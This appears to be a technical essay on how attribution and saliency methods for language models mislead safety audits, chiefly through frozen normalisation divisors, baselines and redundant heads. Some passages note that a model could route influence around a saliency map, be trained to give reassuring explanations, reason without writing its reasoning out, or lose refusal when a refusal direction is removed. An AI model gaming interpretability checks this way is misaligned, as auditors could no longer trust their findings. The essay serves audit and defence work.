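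For each prompt, the program holds the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their observed values. It also adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The connection from feature s to feature t then has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ, with everything else frozen. This is gradient times input with a frozen scale. The connections into a feature add up to its input by construction, so checking the sum can't reveal an effect that runs through a denominator.

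Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by removing features one at a time and measuring how much other features changed. The influence estimated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these changes. This is good enough for choosing which features to test, but the comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph can be used to distinguish features that promote an output from features that suppress it.

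In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the internal activations of the real model and the frozen one. One layer later, the two models' responses had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). Over further layers, the directions diverged gradually, but the sizes diverged badly. The researchers suspect that the missing denominators caused the difference in size. That is plausible, because a change that lengthens the residual stream in the real model also raises the denominator, which dampens the change. Attention can't explain the gap, since they froze the attention weights in both models. Errors in the transcoders probably contribute too, because the sizes diverged more with larger transcoders, even though all the transcoders lacked the same denominators.

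Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. One such tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effects. It also lets the user set features to chosen values and rerun the model, so an auditor can test hypotheses drawn from the graph.

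### Why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs built with frozen attention weights leave out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a question with three options about the year World War II ended, where the correct answer was "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model selected the correct year. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

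*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap. The query and the key behind an attention score are each approximately a sum of features, so multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of features. The method replaces any normalisation layer before the queries and keys with a linear approximation. In the World War II example, the important terms involved "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features there and added them to another option, the model's answer shifted.

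The method explains attention scores before the softmax, not the attention weights. A term that adds 5 to every position's score would look important in the list but wouldn't change any of the weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly explain the competition between positions and have no automatic way to find important inhibitory effects. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead applies ACC++, which uses a single forward pass to look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

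### How far Anthropic relies on its tools

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

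One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. According to Lindsey, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, shows that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

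This judgement is about monitors rather than attribution graphs, although their methods overlap. The J-lens, for example, averages derivatives over many token positions to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that uses relevance propagation in the backward pass. Relevance propagation rules often freeze the normalisation divisors, so an auditor using the lens should check how it treats them.

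### A sum three times too large

A study of refusals shows how easily an attribution can go wrong at a normalisation layer. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) investigated what determines whether OLMo-3, an open language model, refuses a harmful request. This included dividing the refusal signal among the attention heads. The signal is the activation's component along the "refusal direction", which is the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones.

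OLMo-3 normalises the output of each attention block before adding it to the residual stream:

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

Measuring each head's output before the RMSNorm and adding up the results gave 3.05 times the true total. When Reblitz-Richardson multiplied each entry of a head's output by γ/RMS, using the learned γ and the divisor observed on that input, the sum was 0.9999 times the true total. Llama-3.1 has no normalisation at this point, so it needed no correction, and its sum was 1.0008 times the true total.

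Each layer has its own divisor, so dividing every score by 3.05 would not have been enough. Suppose one head writes 7 in a layer that divides by 7, and another writes 2 in a layer that divides by 1. The correct scores are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The uncorrected scores add up to 9 and wrongly rank the first head above the second.

The corrected scores still use a frozen scale, so a sum of 0.9999 doesn't show what would happen if someone removed a head. Removal might matter more in OLMo-3 than in models that normalise only block inputs. A head makes up a larger part of its own layer's attention output than of the whole residual stream, so removing it can change the divisor more.

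The error didn't affect the main finding, because that finding comes from running the model with activations swapped between matched requests. When Reblitz-Richardson limited the swap to 16 directions associated with moral content, it reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. He concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm. (With 42 pairs of requests for refusal, a confidence interval for a related measure of the difference still included zero.)

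### Training a model on its saliency scores

Attribution scores can also become part of a model's training. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to base its reasoning on the relevant part of the picture. People had marked that part with a box on 8,080 images. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, a reward for the right format, and a third reward equal to

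(saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole image)

The saliency of an image patch is its direct contribution, through the attention heads, to the score of a generated word. The calculation leaves out the patch's contributions through later MLPs and sets negative contributions to zero. The paper describes RMSNorm as a linear operation and takes its divisor from the final representation. RMSNorm is linear only if the divisor is constant, so the divisor is another frozen scale.

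For a single generated word, the value of the final divisor doesn't affect the reward, because it scales every patch's contribution equally and cancels in the ratio. But the contributions leave out each patch's effect on the divisor itself. A patch outside the box could therefore lower the model's confidence by making the final vector longer, and the reward would not change.

*Saliency-R1* acknowledges that its maps may not be the most faithful available but defends them as fast enough to use in training. In a test on photo captions with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the 5% of pixels that the maps marked as most salient reduced the normalised likelihood of the model's answer to 71%, compared with 76% for the next-best method, AttnLRP. When the test instead added pixels to a blank image, other methods did better at 15% and 30% of pixels.

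Training with the saliency reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points over the same training without it. The most salient point also fell inside the box in 39% of test images, up from 24% in the original 7-billion-parameter model. The second result is weaker evidence of better reasoning because it was measured with the kind of map that the training rewarded. A model could raise its score by moving the influence of irrelevant patches into routes that the map omits. An auditor should therefore repeat the pixel-removal test on the trained model. Someone could also deliberately train a model to produce reassuring explanations without changing its behaviour.

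### Clearing a component that acts through the scale

A frozen-scale score of zero can lead an auditor to clear a component that affects the output only through the divisor. Suppose a model's first word in response to a harmful request will either begin a refusal or begin to comply. If the refusal's logit is 4 higher, the model complies in 1.8% of samples. Now suppose the final vector gains a component that contributes nothing directly to either logit, is perpendicular to the rest of the vector, and is three quarters as long. The vector becomes 25% longer, which shrinks the margin to 3.2 and more than doubles the compliance rate, to 3.9%.

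A component that acts only by changing the normalisation scale can't change which word is most likely at the final normalisation. Earlier in the network it can affect that choice, because a weaker signal may fail to activate a later feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention a related mechanism. In several models, the norm of the residual stream grows steadily from layer to layer, and one hypothesis is that later layers raise the denominator to weaken old information instead of erasing it. An attribution graph with frozen denominators can't show this. Pruning may hide it further, because it keeps only the most influential nodes and calculates influence with the scale frozen.

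The risk to audits is inferred from this mechanism, not observed in an audit that reached the wrong verdict. But research models do contain components of this kind, such as the entropy neurons, and frozen-scale scores for the heads of GPT-2 Small were off by 49% on average.

### Clearing redundant components one at a time

An auditor may also remove each suspected component separately, see little change and wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Kamath and colleagues had this problem when they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the attention heads, and suspect that heads in later layers compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions for the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues also often find many features with similar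 roles in one graph, which they group before testing.

Refusal may be similarly spread across many heads. In OLMo-3, the leading head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%.

How an auditor removes a direction can also change the audit's conclusion. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer of OLMo-3, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%, with 33 answers changing to refusal and 17 to compliance. He reports that ablating the direction in another experiment lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 0%. His claim that refusal is easy to remove is based on edits to the model's weights. An auditor who ran only the single-layer test might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need this direction to refuse.

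Studies have measured compensation between heads and self-repair within a single softmax in some models. The claim that these effects can cause a mistaken audit verdict is again an inference.

### Blaming a component for an effect of the baseline

An auditor can also make the opposite error and blame a component for a large score that comes mostly from the baseline. In the running example with e = 0.00001, the integrated-gradients score of x₂ from a zero baseline is about seven times the effect of removing x₂, and the score grows as e shrinks. An auditor using this score to look for a component that suppresses the correct answer would overestimate the component's effect by the same factor.

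Attribution graphs avoid this error because they freeze the divisor. The function is then linear from zero, so the stabiliser has no influence. However, freezing the divisor also makes it easier to wrongly clear a component that acts through it.

In safety research, Singh and Chaudhary's study of how Phi-3 models recognise tests comes closest to this error because it used a zero baseline, but there is no evidence that they attributed the recognition to the wrong words. In audits, this error is also inferred from the mechanism rather than observed.

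Reblitz-Richardson describes catching a similar false lead. He inserted an argument for complying into the reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The activation then moved towards compliance along the refusal direction, as one would expect if that direction drove the decision. But the activation moved at least as far along about one in five of 500 random directions with a matching spread, so he didn't count the movement as evidence. He measured a projection rather than an attribution, but the same control works for attribution scores.

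### Checks and their costs

The compute requirements in the table follow from the methods' definitions. Where a number is needed, they are calculated for GPT-2 Small, which has 158 components.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sum of the scores with the change in the output | A missing normalisation, double counting, too few integration steps | One addition per score and at most one extra run |
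| Compare live and frozen scale at the final normalisation | A component that acts through the last divisor | Two dot products per component, no extra run |
| Compare live and frozen scale at earlier layers | A component that acts through an earlier divisor | Two runs per component and, for 100 tokens, 2,500 stored divisors |
| Vary the stabiliser and the baseline's length | A score that comes from the baseline | 1,500 forward and backward passes for five settings with 300 steps each |
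| Remove 10 suspects singly, in pairs and all together | Redundant components | 56 runs |
| Repeat the measurement with random directions | A change that isn't specific to the suspect | Almost nothing for projections, one run per direction for removals |

Checking the sum of the attributions is the obvious first step, since it revealed the error in OLMo-3 with almost no work. It also needs to come before the test of the stabiliser, because inaccurate attributions can look stable in that test. In the running example with 50 steps, reducing the stabiliser from 0.00001 to 0.000001 changes the integrated gradients by less than 0.01, even though their sum is far from 0.6.

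An auditor can vary the baseline's length only if the baseline is not zero. For the input (3, 4), halving the baseline from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.15, 0.2) doesn't change the output at either the input or the baseline, but it raises the integrated-gradients score of x₁ by 0.27 and lowers that of x₂ by the same amount. A verdict that depends on such a shift is therefore weak evidence about the component.

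If the live and frozen scales give different results, the auditor should report both. The live result is the relevant one for the rate of rare harmful answers, because that rate depends on the model's confidence.

Testing every pair of components would take thousands of runs, so the table is based on a list of ten suspects. That list may leave out a backup component. To find one, an auditor can remove all ten suspects together, then also remove each of the other 148 components in turn. This takes 149 runs and shows which components matter only when the suspects are gone.
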